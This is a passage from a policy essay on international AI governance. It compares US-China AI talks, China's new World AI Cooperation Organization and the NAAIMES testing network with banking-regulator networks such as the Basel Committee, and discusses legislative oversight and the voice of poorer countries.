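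Some of these reasons also apply to AI. Both countries would suffer if criminals used a powerful model to attack banks, or if a developer lost control of one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. Chinese specialists joined the international review of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, during a tariff war, even though aircraft technology, like AI, has military uses.

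Market access is a much weaker incentive in AI. The leading American developers do not offer their services in mainland China, and the United States restricts sales of its best chips there. So neither government can promise the other's developers much in return for better supervision.

Secrecy is also harder to overcome, because test results can show what a rival's model can do and where it is vulnerable. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials valued talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to reveal little. The banking precedent therefore supports joint work on testing methods and accident reports more than it supports joint decisions about releasing models.

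### China's institutions and the summits of 2026

China is outside NAAIMES, the network of AI testing institutes. China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and research institutes formed by early 2025 to represent the country in talks abroad. The association has no power over developers, but the Cyberspace Administration of China requires companies to submit certain public AI services for assessment and registration. The agency's 2023 rules for generative AI do not cover models that companies don't offer to the public. A network of regulators would need the agency as a member, but some governments would be reluctant to admit it because it also censors the Chinese internet.

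Chinese and foreign researchers already work together. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and colleagues wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), with contributions from staff at Alibaba and Tencent. The report proposes a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation.

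China has since created its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders, and says Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

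Unlike the Basel Committee, the organisation is based on a treaty, and its members are states rather than regulators. Its stated aim, to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, is too general to show whether it will write rules for developers. Its offer of training may attract countries that NAAIMES has left out, whatever the organisation does about safety.

Earlier that month, 170 countries had met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Judging by the title of a briefing from Brookings, a Washington think tank, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the season's meetings did not bring the two leading AI powers closer. In November the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), to which both belong, reached what its senior Chinese official called an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use,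 China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Wide forums can often agree on general aims such as responsible use, but agreeing on when to hold back a model would be much harder.

### The official channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile built a channel of their own:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials from the two governments discuss AI risks in Geneva |
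| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to new talks on AI safety |
| September 2026 | Negotiators discuss AI during trade talks; the presidents then agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents |
| November 2026 | The presidents agree in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| December 2026 | The presidents are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |

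According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. NAAIMES does similar work without China. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. If each government can decide this for itself, it will be tempted to stay silent about accidents that embarrass it.

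The two governments also seem to want different things. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that his administration tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

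Trade officials, rather than AI regulators, have led much of this work. The September discussion took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade officials can offer a concession on tariffs in return for one on AI, and Verdier thinks specialised regulators cannot make this kind of bargain. But holding the talks within trade consultations also means a trade quarrel could end them. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

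### A small network or a wide one

A small network of like-minded states could begin sooner and share more. Its members might exchange detailed results on biological weapons, which none of them would give to a rival. A wide network would share less and probably adopt weaker rules, but it could include the regulators with legal power over the Chinese developers. The difference matters most when a developer is based outside the small group:

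| What the developer does | What a small network can do | What a wide network could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to its model | Restrict sales in members' markets | Ask the home regulator to delay the release everywhere |
| Publishes the model for anyone to download | Stop members' companies from using it, but not recall copies | Ask the home regulator to act before publication |
| Uses the model only internally | Limit the developer's supply of chips and cloud computing | Ask the home regulator to inspect |

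The last column assumes that the home regulator has the necessary powers and is willing to use them. If it is unwilling, a wide network has no more control over the developer than a small one. But the home government would have agreed to the standard, so the other governments would at least have grounds to object.

The best argument for including China is that anyone can download open-source models. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. A small network without China could keep such a model out of its members' banks and hospitals, but it couldn't stop criminals from downloading it.

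The United States might also end up outside a small network. American officials take part in NAAIMES, but their government opposes binding rules for its developers. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could agree on stricter rules among themselves, but most of the leading developers would then be based outside the group. The group's main tool would be access to its markets, and the US government has already threatened Britain and Canada for using that tool.

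A sensible compromise would be a wide network for sharing incident reports and testing methods, with a smaller group inside it for dangerous test results. The network could admit regulators based on their legal powers, as IOSCO does, rather than their countries' alliances. Slaughter also recommends clear criteria for joining and remaining in a network. The United States and China might both fail to qualify today, because American testers have no legal right to examine a model and Chinese rules don't cover internal models.

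Members can also exclude a government later if relations collapse. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Bank for International Settlements suspended the Russian central bank from its meetings, though the central bank is still on the Basel Committee's list of members.

### Answering to legislatures

Critics say networks let officials make policy abroad without the consent of elected legislatures. Slaughter answers that these officials have no more power to carry out a network's decisions than their own political systems give them. She wants legislatures to hold officials responsible for their work in networks, as they do for their work at home, and to form their own networks so they can keep up. She concedes that politicians may care more about whether a proposal comes from abroad than about what it contains.

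The international lawyer Philip Alston objected in 1997 that networks move decisions out of relatively open settings and into back rooms. A legislature can reject the finished text, but by then its own officials have promised to support it and other countries expect them to keep that promise. America's community banks complained similarly about Basel II, because they noticed the decision on internal models only when it was hard to reverse.

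Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican on the US House Financial Services Committee, took up the argument in January 2017 in a letter to Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve. He accused the Federal Reserve of negotiating international standards without transparency or proper authority, and told it to stop until President Trump had appointed his own officials. Yellen replied that the Federal Reserve had the authority, that the standards were not binding, and that American regulators would seek public comment before adopting any of them. The Federal Reserve kept negotiating, and the Basel Committee completed Basel III that December.

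Yellen was right about the law, as the United States showed by still not having adopted the last part of Basel III nine years later. McHenry had a better case about timing, because public comment in the United States usually comes after the international text is finished, when American officials can depart from it only by breaking with their partners.

Congress adopted a partial remedy for insurance in 2018, when it required American officials to study the effects of an international capital standard for insurers, and to invite public comment on the study, before agreeing to the standard. Agencies can also leave a network when their government's politics change. The Federal Reserve quit a group of central banks working on climate risk in January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, saying the group's work had gone beyond the Fed's mandate.

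AI standards could bypass legislatures more easily than bank capital rules do. If developers voluntarily followed a network's tests, and insurers and business customers came to expect them, the tests could become a normal requirement without anyone voting on them.

Legislatures could require their representatives to publish a proposed AI standard and take comments before agreeing to it. The requirement need not cover routine updates to the tests. Technical staff could report those updates to the legislature once or twice a year.

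### Countries without a seat

Most countries will have no frontier developer and no seat, but they may still have to accept the network's standards. Banking supervisors have tried to give such countries a voice. The FSB set up six regional groups in 2011, which brought in about 70 more jurisdictions. The Basel Committee has a consultative group that includes supervisors from Ghana, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines. These groups let outsiders comment early but not block a standard.

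There is little public evidence that poorer countries have changed a Basel standard by replying to consultations. A better-documented success concerns letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter. These promises usually last a few months, but Basel II required banks that used their own models to treat many of the promises as lasting at least a year, which raised the capital those banks needed. In 2011 the Basel Committee dropped this requirement for certain kinds of trade finance, partly to help low-income countries. The World Bank and the World Trade Organization had taken part in the discussions, and the G20 had asked for a review. Poorer countries may therefore do better if an institution with its own experts takes up their case than if they reply to a consultation separately.

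A country can also gain some influence by choosing between rival models. According to an American Bar Association report that Slaughter cites, Argentina, Brazil and Chile combined American and European approaches in their competition laws. Countries courted by both NAAIMES and China's new organisation could similarly combine approaches to AI. But developers might then favour the less demanding set of rules.

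Some countries also need money to take part. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. They also want small groups of countries to try out rules together and publish what they learn, as financial regulators already do with new products.

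An AI network could go further by giving each region a seat in its working groups and paying the official's salary and travel from a common fund. Kenya is the only African member of NAAIMES. An official who joined while the first draft was being written would probably have more influence than dozens of governments that commented on the final draft.
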